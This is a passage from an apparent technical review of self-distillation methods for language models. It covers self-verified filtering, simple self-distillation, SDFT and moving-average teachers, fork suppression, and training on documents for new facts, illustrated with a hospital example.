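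On mathematics problems, filtering with most methods of judging answers did not improve accuracy for the smallest models. Larger models did improve, and their gains, relative to the room left for improvement, tended to grow with pretraining compute. Combining different kinds of methods also helped. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best single method raised the accuracy of the accepted answers by 5.3 points, while requiring answers to pass two methods raised it by 7.7.

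The gain from filtering by the model's own judgement varied greatly between subjects. On small sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter model was right 8.8 per cent of the time, and filtering added 17.0 points. On trivia questions, the same model was right 41 per cent of the time, and filtering added less than one point. A model can check a sudoku by looking along the rows and columns, but to check who won a battle or which drug treats a disease, it needs the same fact it needed to answer the question.

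In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and tested them after every pass through the data. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When they later trained on something else, they kept the ability to recognise facts better than the ability to produce them. GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern with basketball scores from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. If it filtered a set of answers at those rates, and half of them were right to begin with, 87 per cent of the answers it kept would be right.

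The two findings probably differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves, whereas in self-distillation the model generates the false answers because it assigns them relatively high probability. The gap also appears only for facts the model has partly learned, not for those it has learned well or hardly seen.

Davidson and colleagues found that when they replaced an old fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If a hospital trained its model on a revised guideline and then used that model to filter the generated data, it could still accept answers that gave the old dose.

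Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of questions and found that models gained least from judging their own answers and more from a judge in another model family. Better problem solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving problems, since Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of their outputs, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for some older models.

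### Self-Verified Distillation

Lee and Liang nevertheless got useful results from Qwen3 models judging themselves, with a much stricter procedure. The model writes eight candidate answers to each question and puts each candidate through three checks:

1. Consistency. The model sees only the answer and guesses which question it was meant for. It then compares its guess with the real question, which exposes answers that miss the point.
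2. Factual errors. The model looks for false claims, miscalculations and faulty logic.
3. Correctness. The model works out its own solution and accepts the candidate only if it is complete and at least 95 per cent correct.

The model runs every check five times, and a single negative verdict removes the candidate. The first candidate to receive 15 positive verdicts goes into the training set. When Lee and Liang kept every accepted candidate instead, the average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points, perhaps because questions with many accepted answers made up too much of the data.

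The table shows percentage scores before and after training. The tests are two mathematics competitions, two sets of expert-level questions and two periods of LiveCodeBench.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 9.7 → 12.7 | 59.3 → 69.3 | 62.0 → 64.7 |
| HMMT | 6.7 → 10.0 | 39.3 → 46.0 | 42.3 → 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16.7 → 26.4 | 50.8 → 60.4 | 61.1 → 63.1 |
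| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.3 → 11.4 | 8.5 → 10.0 | 8.7 → 12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 9.0 → 11.3 | 45.1 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 42.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 37.5 → 41.9 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

Seventeen of the 18 scores rose, but some gains are less meaningful than they seem. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The smallest model started well below that and ended just above it, which suggests that it learned to give answers in the expected form. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain in mathematics is three more problems solved per attempt, on average.

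Lee and Liang also separated the effect of the checks from that of training on self-written answers. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, the average gain was 2.4 points without a filter, 4.9 with one simple question about correctness repeated five times, and 8.4 with the three checks. The three checks may work better because they test for different faults. But they also require 15 verdicts, while the simple check requires five, so some of the advantage could come from greater strictness. In science, training on unfiltered answers produced more than half of the full method's gain. Some of the improvement therefore did not depend on the model's judgement, which partly reconciles these results with those of Lu and colleagues.

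#### What unanimity does

Requiring every verdict to be positive also rejects many right answers. If each verdict on a right answer has an independent 97 per cent chance of being positive, all 15 will be positive with probability 0.97¹⁵, or 63 per cent. For a wrong answer with a 70 per cent chance per verdict, the probability is less than 0.5 per cent. Of 600 right and 400 wrong answers, the filter would keep about 380 right ones and two wrong ones.

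However, verdicts from one model are not independent, because they all come from the same weights. Suppose that 100 of the 400 wrong answers reflect errors the model makes confidently and consistently, so that they pass each verdict as easily as right answers do. About 63 of them would survive, and the data would be 85 per cent right instead of more than 99 per cent. Repeating a question helps filter out random errors in the verdicts but does little about consistent ones. A hospital should worry most about these confident errors, because the model's verdicts do not distinguish them from right answers.

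A strict filter also needs many candidate answers per question. With one candidate, repeating each check five times raised scores on the two mathematics tests by only 1.0 and 2.0 points, compared with 4.4 and 2.7 for three repeats. With eight candidates, five repeats raised them by 10.0 and 6.7 points. If the model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and the filter keeps 63 per cent of correct answers, one candidate yields a usable answer 38 per cent of the time, and eight yield at least one 98 per cent of the time. If the model is correct only 10 per cent of the time, these figures fall to 6 and 41 per cent. The filter therefore skews the training data towards easy questions, even when every answer it accepts is correct.

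Generating and checking eight candidates takes up to 168 calls to the model per question, or nearly 15 million for the whole collection, all before the model goes into use. Lee and Liang also tried running the same checks on each test question instead of training on the results. The trained models did better in five of six comparisons in mathematics, using a single call per question.

The method does not train on known answers, but Lee and Liang used graded tests to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep. A hospital that copied the procedure would need a small set of marked answers to make the same choice.

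### Simple Self-Distillation

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then fine-tuned the model on the results. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, and never ran the programs to check them.

All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested improved on LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent, and the other five gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. On the hardest problems, the share that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1 to 54.1 per cent, so the training had not narrowed the model to a single approach. Zhang and colleagues tried many settings on these same 131 problems, which may overstate the gain. On 374 older problems, the gain was still 8.5 points.

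#### Temperature and truncation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to how the model picks words when it writes the training data. The temperature, T, controls how varied its choices are. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a T above 1 makes unlikely words more likely. Truncation then removes the least likely words. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, T was 1.6, and truncation kept at most 20 words, and only as many as it took to reach 80 per cent of the total probability.

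These settings have different effects at different points in a program. At some points, which Zhang and colleagues call locks, only one word is correct, such as the name of a variable the program has just defined. At others, which they call forks, several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive function. The table shows the effect of their settings on an invented example of each.

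| | Model's original probabilities | Probabilities in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | 99% for the correct word, 0.1% for each of ten wrong ones | 100% for the correct word |
| Fork | 55%, 25%, 12% and 8% for four workable words | 50%, 31%, 19% and 0% |

In the generated data, wrong words disappear at locks, where the next word is nearly fixed, and the leading options become more even at forks, where several approaches are reasonable. A model trained on this data makes fewer errors at locks and varies its approach more at forks. Changing the original model's temperature cannot do both, because a setting high enough to add variety at forks also adds errors at locks. Adjusting the temperature moved Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score only between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent.

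An extreme test supports this explanation. With the temperature at 2.0 and no truncation, about 62 per cent of the outputs contained no usable code and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on these outputs still raised the score from 42.4 to 48.1 per cent, so correct programs can hardly have been the main cause of the improvement.

The gains did not always extend beyond programming contests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell from 47.5 to 31.7 per cent on tasks that involved writing shell commands. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began answering mathematics questions with blocks of code instead of a number.

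### Why the two results on unfiltered code differ

Lee and Liang also trained Qwen3-4B on unfiltered programs, and its score fell from 45.1 to 43.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench v5 and from 37.5 to 36.4 per cent on v6. Unfiltered answers did help in mathematics and science.

Their model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the closest comparison from Zhang and colleagues is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which gained 3.3 points. The disagreement is much smaller than the headline gain of 12.9 points suggests, and the two experiments also differed in several ways.

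| | Lee and Liang, Qwen3-4B | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature when writing the data | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Truncation | Top 95% of probability | At most 20 words, top 95% of probability |
| Longest answer allowed | About 33,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
| Programming questions | About 9,000, some asking for the shortest possible program | About 10,000 from competitions |
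| Training | 4,000 steps of 64 examples | 300 steps of 32 examples |
| Highest learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |

Under Zhang and colleagues' theory, the explanation would be temperature. If a model prefers one option to another by four to one, a temperature of 0.8 increases the preference to nearly six to one, while 1.1 reduces it to about 3.5 to one. Lee and Liang's data would therefore have narrowed the choices at forks. But Zhang and colleagues also used 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with stricter truncation, and that model gained 3.5 points, so a low temperature alone does not seem enough to cause harm.

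The amount of training is at least as plausible a cause. Lee and Liang's run covered 256,000 examples, against 9,600 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and made larger adjustments. With one answer per question, their run made about 28 passes through the programming data, compared with about ten in science and five in mathematics. A model trained on the same faulty program 28 times may memorise its faults, whereas a single pass mostly shifts general habits of word choice. This would explain why only programming suffered. However, Lee and Liang chose the best saved version of each model, which should have limited the damage from training too long.

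The length limit may also have contributed to the fall of one or two points. Lee and Liang discarded answers that were cut off, and these were probably attempts at the harder problems. A fall this small in a single training run could also be due to chance.

Neither team tested the other's settings, so the cause of their different results remains uncertain. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two methods improve different things. Simple Self-Distillation changes how a model chooses among words, while a filter changes which answers it learns from. One experiment succeeded with raw data, but filtering that data might still have helped. Zhou and colleagues kept the number of training answers fixed and found that training on correct programs worked clearly better than training on incorrect ones.

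The case for a filter is stronger for the hospital than for programming. More reliable word choice could help a model use what it has already learned, but it provides no information about which of two doses is correct. If the model assigns the highest probability to the wrong dose, truncation can remove the correct one from the training data entirely.

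## Training on the generated data

After filtering, the hospital has a set of questions, each with an accepted answer. SFT can train the student to copy that answer, or the teacher can use it as a hint while scoring the student's own attempt. The choice affects how much harm a wrong accepted answer does.

### The two losses

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Let x be the question, z the generated answer and zⱼ its token number j. SFT minimises

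L(copy) = − Σⱼ ln p( zⱼ | x, z₁…zⱼ₋₁ ),

where p is the probability the student gives to each token after the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. Every token of z counts as correct, including any mistakes.

When the answer serves as a hint, the student first writes its own attempt y, which has T tokens. The loss is then

L(context) = (1/T) Σₜ D( q( · | x, z, y₁…yₜ₋₁ ) ‖ p( · | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁ ) ).

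Here q is the teacher's set of predictions, p is the student's, the dot stands for every possible next token, and D is a divergence such as KL. Both models predict the next token after the same words of the student's attempt, but only the teacher has z in its prompt, and training changes only the student.

Suppose the question is "A patient on ramipril has a potassium level of 6.1. What should change?" and the generated answer is "Stop the ramipril, because it raises potassium." The student writes "Continue the ramipril unchanged." The table uses invented probabilities to show how the loss is calculated for the student's answer.

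| Word the student wrote | Student's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Continue 0.6, Stop 0.3, other 0.1 | Continue 0.1, Stop 0.8, other 0.1 | 0.61 |
| the | the 0.9, other 0.1 | the 0.9, other 0.1 | 0 |
| ramipril | ramipril 0.9, other 0.1 | ramipril 0.9, other 0.1 | 0 |
| unchanged | unchanged 0.7, only 0.1, other 0.2 | unchanged 0.3, only 0.5, other 0.2 | 0.55 |

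The loss is the average of the last column, 0.29. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of these methods, shows how it changes the student. The adjustment to each possible word is proportional to the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for that word. At the start of the sentence, training therefore raises "Stop" and lowers "Continue" by equal amounts. At "the" and "ramipril" it changes nothing. At the last word, the teacher has to continue from a mistake and favours "only", which could lead to "only if the potassium falls".

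SFT would also make the student more likely to write "Stop", as though a teacher had given that word a probability of 1, but it would not teach the student what to write after "Continue the ramipril".

Scoring is fairly fast because the teacher generates no text and can process all the positions at once. It does need memory, because each model produces over 150 million probabilities for an attempt of 1,024 tokens with a vocabulary of about 150,000.

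### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

SDFT, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, starts from expert demonstrations, but a generated answer can take their place. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student answers a question once, with only the question in its prompt.
2. The teacher receives the question and a demonstration, labelled as an example of a response. The prompt then asks for "a response of your own, including the thinking process", which discourages the teacher from repeating the demonstration.
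3. Both models give their probabilities for each next word of the student's attempt, and training moves the student's towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's new weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked better. For the first word of the ramipril example, forward KL is 0.61 and reverse KL is 0.78, because reverse KL penalises the unwanted "Continue" more heavily. Robert and Qader also note a preference for forward KL in the paper that introduced on-policy self-distillation from worked solutions. *On-Policy Self-Training* instead uses a blend closer to reverse KL. The blend cannot exceed about 0.50 for any word, so one strange word in a generated hint cannot dominate the training.

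The loss does not account for how an early word affects what the student writes later. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a calculation that does and saw no measurable benefit. Sampling several answers per question also made little difference.

#### Is the teacher good enough?

The method depends on the demonstration making the teacher better than the student. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on ToolAlpaca, a set of tasks in which a model reads descriptions of software tools and must choose the right command for a user's request. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on 42 per cent of the tasks without a demonstration and 100 per cent with one.

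The teacher's perfect score means little by itself, because the demonstration contains the correct command and the teacher could have copied it. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. This is better evidence, although a model that has the right answer can also work backwards from it to an argument.

The teacher gave correct answers while its predictions stayed closer to the base model's than those of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Its KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model. This difference matters because large changes tend to make a model forget earlier abilities.

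SDFT works poorly when the model is too weak to teach itself well. A version with 3 billion parameters made such poor use of demonstrations that SDFT did worse than SFT, which is a problem for a hospital whose machines can run only the smallest models. The method also had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, because the teacher has the same tendency to answer directly.

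#### Why not save the teacher's answers?

Collecting a good teacher's answers once and training the student on them would take the least compute. Shenfeld and colleagues tried this on the tool tasks in two ways. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers, and they trained it to match the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of those answers. Both worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations, but neither matched training on the student's own attempts. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from correcting the student's own mistakes.

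Gkountouras and colleagues found a similar difference with their 83 competition questions. SFT on the chosen solution to each question raised accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 10.5 for training on scored attempts from the model itself. Some of this gap may be due to the amount of data, since SFT had one solution per question and the other method had 32 attempts. The model generated these attempts at the start of each pass through the data, so they need not come from its latest version.

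Generating new attempts during training is expensive. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long.

#### Inherited phrases

The student can learn habits that make sense only with the teacher's prompt. Some SDFT students began their answers with "Based on the text..." or "Following the example..." when they had no text or example. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely removed these phrases without lowering accuracy, but Shenfeld and colleagues consider this a makeshift fix. In a hospital, such phrases could mislead a doctor into thinking the model had consulted a document.

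### The moving-average teacher

After each step, SDFT updates the teacher by the rule

new teacher weights = (1 − β) × old teacher weights + β × student weights.

If β is 0.05, the original weights still make up about 36 per cent of the teacher's weighted average after 20 steps. A β of 0 freezes the teacher, and a β of 1 makes it identical to the current student apart from the hint in its prompt.

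Using the current student as the teacher can make training collapse. When Gkountouras and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell to zero, compared with 72.1 per cent with a frozen teacher. The loss reached exactly zero within five steps, and every attempt ran to the length limit without giving an answer. Zero loss normally indicates success, but a model that ignores its prompt also reaches it, because it makes the same predictions with or without the hint. A hospital should therefore read some of the student's answers during training instead of relying on the loss.

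There is less agreement on whether the teacher should be frozen or move slowly. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher was stable but gave worse results, because it did not benefit from what the student had learned. On-Policy Self-Training had its best score with a β of 0.05, and both faster and slower updates did worse:

| β | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects (%) |
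|---|---|
| 1.00 (current student) | 38.1 |
| 0.20 | 44.2 |
| 0.05 | 47.7 |
| 0.01 | 45.2 |

The untrained model scored 37.5. The averaged teacher was also the better model to use afterwards, since the student itself scored only 45.9.

*It Takes Two* (2026), which trained models to handle private information appropriately, settled on a much slower rate of 0.001. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and general ability, and a β of 0.05 caused both to collapse. That paper aimed to transfer safe behaviour from languages where the model already had it to languages where it did not. The original model was a good teacher for this, so updating it could only make it worse. A moving teacher seems more useful when the student is learning things that the original model could not do well even with a hint.

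### On-Policy Self-Training from start to finish

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues built a pipeline in which people supplied only the topic names. They used two small Google models, Gemma 4 E2B and the larger E4B.

1. Writing. The model receives a topic such as "college_mathematics" and a prompt that describes it as an expert exam writer. It writes a graduate-level multiple-choice question, a step-by-step solution (the rationale) and the letter of the correct option.
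2. Checking the answer. The model solves the question again without its earlier solution. It then rewords the question and solves the new version. The question survives only if both answers match the original, which removes questions whose answer depends on the exact wording.
3. Removing easy questions. The student attempts the question several times. If every attempt gives the recorded answer, the question is too easy to be useful and the pipeline drops it.
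4. Training. The student attempts each remaining question. The teacher has the rationale and answer in its prompt, with an instruction not to mention them, and the student trains on L(context).

The main MMLU run for the smaller model repeated this for seven rounds, with 285 generated questions per round. The table shows what each filter added.

| Training data | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.5 |
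| All generated questions | 42.7 |
| Questions that passed the answer check | 45.4 |
| The same, without the easy questions | 47.7 |

Training without any filter produced about half of the gain. Of the two filters, the one that removed questions the model had nothing left to learn from helped nearly as much as the one that removed unreliable questions.

The model got these scores by picking an option immediately. When it could reason before answering, it scored 69.9 per cent before training and 71.1 after. Most of the ten-point gain therefore came on questions it could probably have answered without the training, given time to reason. A hospital that lets its model reason first should expect a smaller gain, at least on questions of this kind.

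#### Three ways to train on the same data

Sick and colleagues also trained the models on the same generated data with SFT and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, gives each a reward, and raises the probability of answers that score above the group average. Here, answers earned rewards for agreeing with the answer in the generated data. The table shows average scores over three or four tests, in per cent.

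| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, answering immediately | 38.3 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| E2B, reasoning first | 58.4 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| E4B, answering immediately | 46.1 | 50.9 | 47.3 | 52.2 |
| E4B, reasoning first | 71.3 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 |

Self-distillation had the best average in every row, but the comparison slightly favours it because its scores are for the averaged teacher. On MMLU, averaging added 1.8 points for the smaller model. Without averaging, the student still scored 45.9, against 38.3 for SFT and 37.3 for GRPO.

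The MMLU score also depended on the hint given to the teacher. It reached 40.6 per cent with no hint and 40.2 per cent with a hint from a different question on the same topic. It reached 44.6 per cent with the answer alone as the hint, 45.8 per cent with the rationale alone, and 47.7 per cent with both. The small gain without a hint probably came from training towards an averaged copy of the model.

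#### Deliberately wrong answers

To see what happens when a filter fails, Sick and colleagues turned both filters off and replaced some of the generated answers with wrong ones.

| Share of answers replaced | SFT, MMLU (%) | Self-distillation, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| 25% | 38.1 | 42.1 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| 75% | 33.1 | 40.8 |

With three-quarters of the answers replaced, SFT lost 5.7 points and ended below the untrained model, while self-distillation lost 1.9 points and stayed above it. Sick and colleagues explain that a teacher combines the hint with its existing knowledge, so a wrong hint changes its predictions only to the extent that the error is plausible given that knowledge.

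The final score of 40.8 is almost the same as the 40.6 the method reached without a hint. Bad hints apparently did little harm because the teacher mostly ignored them, so the student learned little from them.

The test is also easier than real use, because the experimenters supplied the wrong answers, and a model's own errors are harder for it to reject. If the hospital's model is already highly confident in the wrong dose, putting that dose in the teacher's prompt will only increase its confidence.

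### Comparing design choices

*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several additions to self-distillation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same data, method of sampling attempts and training settings for each. The teacher's hints were reference answers from existing datasets. The scores are averages over six tests of science, common sense, programming and tool use.

| Method | How it works | Average (%) |
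|---|---|---|
| Simple Self-Distillation | Copies the model's own unfiltered answers | 67.3 |
| No training | | 67.9 |
| SFT | Copies the reference answers | 68.3 |
| SDFT | Uses a teacher with a demonstration | 70.1 |
| Clipping | Limits the loss from any one word | 70.3 |
| Contrast | Also moves the student away from a teacher with a wrong answer in its prompt | 71.9 |
| Feature matching | Also matches the teacher's internal activations | 72.1 |
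| Agreement | Gives less weight to attempts whose score varies with the examples in the prompt | 72.5 |
| Moving average | Updates the teacher slowly | 72.5 |
| All five additions | | 73.3 |

The methods with an informed teacher did better than copying, which fits the results of Shenfeld and colleagues. How those methods rank against each other is much less certain. SDFT as Shenfeld and colleagues describe it already includes a moving-average teacher, yet Jin and colleagues' SDFT run scored 2.4 points below their moving-average run. Either Jin and colleagues left the averaging out of SDFT, or other settings affected the scores as much as most of the additions did.

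Removing agreement from the combined method lowered the score on a science test by 3.5 points, more than removing any other addition. But the method's formula and settings keep the weight of every word between 0.99 and 1. Such small adjustments are unlikely to account for 3.5 points, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Half of the combined method's 5.4-point gain over the untrained model came from a single test, ToolAlpaca, where the score rose from 61.8 to 77.9 per cent. Using all five additions took an estimated 2.6 times as much energy per training token as using the moving average alone, and scored only 0.8 points higher. For most purposes the moving average would be the sensible choice. Even that may be unnecessary, because in a separate test on science questions, a moving-average teacher at its best update rate beat a frozen teacher by only 0.3 points.

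Jin and colleagues also introduced errors into 5 to 20 per cent of the answers in the teacher's prompt. The combined method stayed within 0.8 points of its clean-data score, while SFT lost 5.2 points when the errors were in the text it was trained to copy. This supports the result of Sick and colleagues with a different model and reference answers.

### When a hint damages reasoning

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines two conflicting results from SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a method in which the teacher's hint can be a correct solution or feedback such as an error message. SDPO shortened answers in both chemistry and mathematics, but accuracy rose in chemistry and fell in mathematics.

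To find out why, they took 100 problems that a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved only some of the time. They gave the model progressively more help and counted how often ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in its responses.

| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
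| The final part of a solution, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that is given the solution does not need to express doubt or try alternatives. Kim and colleagues argue that a student trained on that model's answers learns to answer with the same confidence but lacks the information that justified it.

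Researchers fine-tuned a model on either 800 correct answers written without help or 800 correct answers written with the full solution. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8 per cent. It scored 51.0 per cent after training on the unaided answers and 20.2 per cent after training on the aided ones. Both sets contained only correct answers, so even a perfect filter for wrong answers would not have prevented the drop.

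Training on the student's own attempts did not prevent the problem. With a full solution in the teacher's prompt, SDPO reduced the AIME score by about 40 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. Leaving the reasoning out of the solution reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. A moving-average teacher did more damage than a frozen one, because each gain in the student's confidence made the teacher more confident too.

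Kim and colleagues then penalised the ten words directly during GRPO training. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than with SDPO. This is evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the harm, but the words themselves may not matter, since a model that stops writing "wait" probably also stops doing the checking that follows it.

#### Why chemistry improved

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the two subjects to how varied the questions were. The chemistry data had 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions were of the same types. The mathematics data had 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests included types that were not in the training data.

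With SDPO, Qwen3-8B learned quickly from subsets of up to 128 of the mathematics problems, and its answers became up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, SDPO began to fall behind GRPO. Performance on new competition problems suffered most when the training set was smallest. Short, confident answers work for familiar tasks, but on an unfamiliar problem the model may need to notice that its first idea is wrong.

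Reading laboratory values from letters in a standard format resembles the chemistry tasks, and a hospital might welcome shorter answers there. Diagnosing an unusual patient is closer to the mathematics tasks, so the hospital should test any trained model on cases unlike those in its training data.

#### Fork suppression

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found the same kind of damage in five models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. After self-distillation with full solutions in the teacher's prompt, their average accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

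They separated the effect of the solution from that of the training method by giving one student, Qwen3-1.7B, different teachers.

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with only the question | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the question and solution | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the question and solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher improved the student when the teacher was given only the question, but harmed the student when the teacher was also given the solution. The training attempts had the same length limit in both cases, so short training texts cannot be the whole explanation. A hint that contained only the final answer did less harm than a full solution.

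Kaur and colleagues base their explanation on the forks described by Zhang and colleagues, which are points where several continuations could work. With a full solution in the prompt, the share of positions that were forks fell from about 8.3 to 3.5 per cent in a thinking model, but hardly changed in a model that answers more directly. Where forks disappear, the teacher gives the alternatives little probability, so training discourages words that change direction. In one attempt that eventually reached the right answer, a teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a probability more than 300,000 times lower than the student did. Kaur and colleagues call this fork suppression, but say they have not shown that it caused the lower scores.

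The damage appeared mainly when the models could reason at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they reached an answer sooner. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, they did no better and often did worse. A hospital that tested its model only with a low token limit could miss the problem.

A hint does not necessarily have this effect in every field. On medical questions, SDFT raised the accuracy of the thinking model Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent and shortened its answers by only 9 per cent. The demonstrations contained no chain of reasoning, so the teacher still had to generate its own. This is consistent with the finding that short hints do less damage, but the result may also reflect how much the questions differed from competition mathematics.

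### How much the solution contributes

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) questioned whether self-distillation works because of the solution. They tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics.

The teacher solved more problems when it was given a solution. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed twelve times in a row, its accuracy rose from 1.1 per cent with only the problem to 64.2 per cent with the solution. The solution also helped it recover from a student's mistake, raising its success rate from 66.0 to 88.5 per cent.

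Qiu and Agarwal tested whether the teachers could recognise a student's mistakes by giving them pairs of unfinished attempts, one correct so far and one containing an error. Even with the solution, the teachers identified only 13 to 26 per cent of the errors. They judged both attempts in a pair correctly at most 13 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The teachers could apparently reach the right answer by following the solution without detecting where the student had gone wrong. This weakens the idea that a model can correct its own attempts because judging is easier than generating. However, the teachers had to give explicit verdicts, and their word probabilities might contain information that the verdicts do not.

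The largest lasting gains came when Qiu and Agarwal used a Qwen3 teacher in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, to score a student with thinking mode off. The student improved whether or not the teacher had the solution. With a teacher that had only the problem, the 4-billion-parameter student did 15.2 points better after 100 training steps, and the 8-billion-parameter student did 8.6 points better. Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage, because the student learns to do quickly what the same model could already do slowly.

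By contrast, Sick and colleagues lost most of their gain when they removed the hint. Their teacher and student always used the same mode, so the teacher had no advantage from its mode to pass on. Their questions were also mostly multiple choice, where knowing the right option may help the teacher more than a worked solution does halfway through a long proof.

The hospital can find out which explanation applies to its model by training a second student with a teacher that is given only the questions. If that student does equally well, the generated answers have added nothing, and the hospital can skip writing and filtering them.

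## Learning new facts from the field's documents

New or private facts have to come from documents. If the hospital changed one of its treatment protocols last month, the model can write a thousand answers about the new protocol, but each is a guess based on older protocols from elsewhere. Neither taking a vote among the answers nor having the model judge them can show which guess is right.

Documents can also help with facts that were already in a model's training data. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, which was part of its original training data. The model got 7.4 per cent right.

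### From a passage to training data

Continued pretraining, which trains the model to predict each next word of the documents, is the obvious approach but works badly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on short passages, which raised its accuracy on questions about them only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) found that next-word training on financial documents produced near-perfect recitation but poor answers to other kinds of question about the same text.

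Most methods therefore have a model rewrite the documents first:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages.
2. A model reads each passage and writes questions and answers, paraphrases or study notes about it.
3. The student trains on this new text without seeing the passage. It either copies the text by SFT or matches the probabilities of a teacher that still has the passage in its prompt.

The questions have to make sense without the passage, because the student model is not given it. For example, the student can't learn anything from "What dose does the table recommend?" without the table.

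### A test on the disasters of 2025

Shenfeld and colleagues tested SDFT on facts that their model could not have known. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was released before 2025, on nine Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that year, about 200,000 tokens in all. The test included direct questions, such as which regions the Myanmar earthquake affected, and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

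| Method | All details correct (%) | Nothing false, details may be missing (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pretraining | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Untrained model given the correct article | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The results on indirect questions are the most impressive, because they suggest that the student can use the facts as well as repeat them. But the method was only partly self-distillation. Qwen was its own teacher, but its prompt contained the article and an answer from GPT-5, a much stronger model that also wrote the questions. When the teacher had only the article, strict accuracy fell from 89 to 75 per cent, below the 80 per cent that SFT reached by training on GPT-5's answers. A hospital that cannot send its documents to an outside model should therefore not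 expect to reach 89 per cent.

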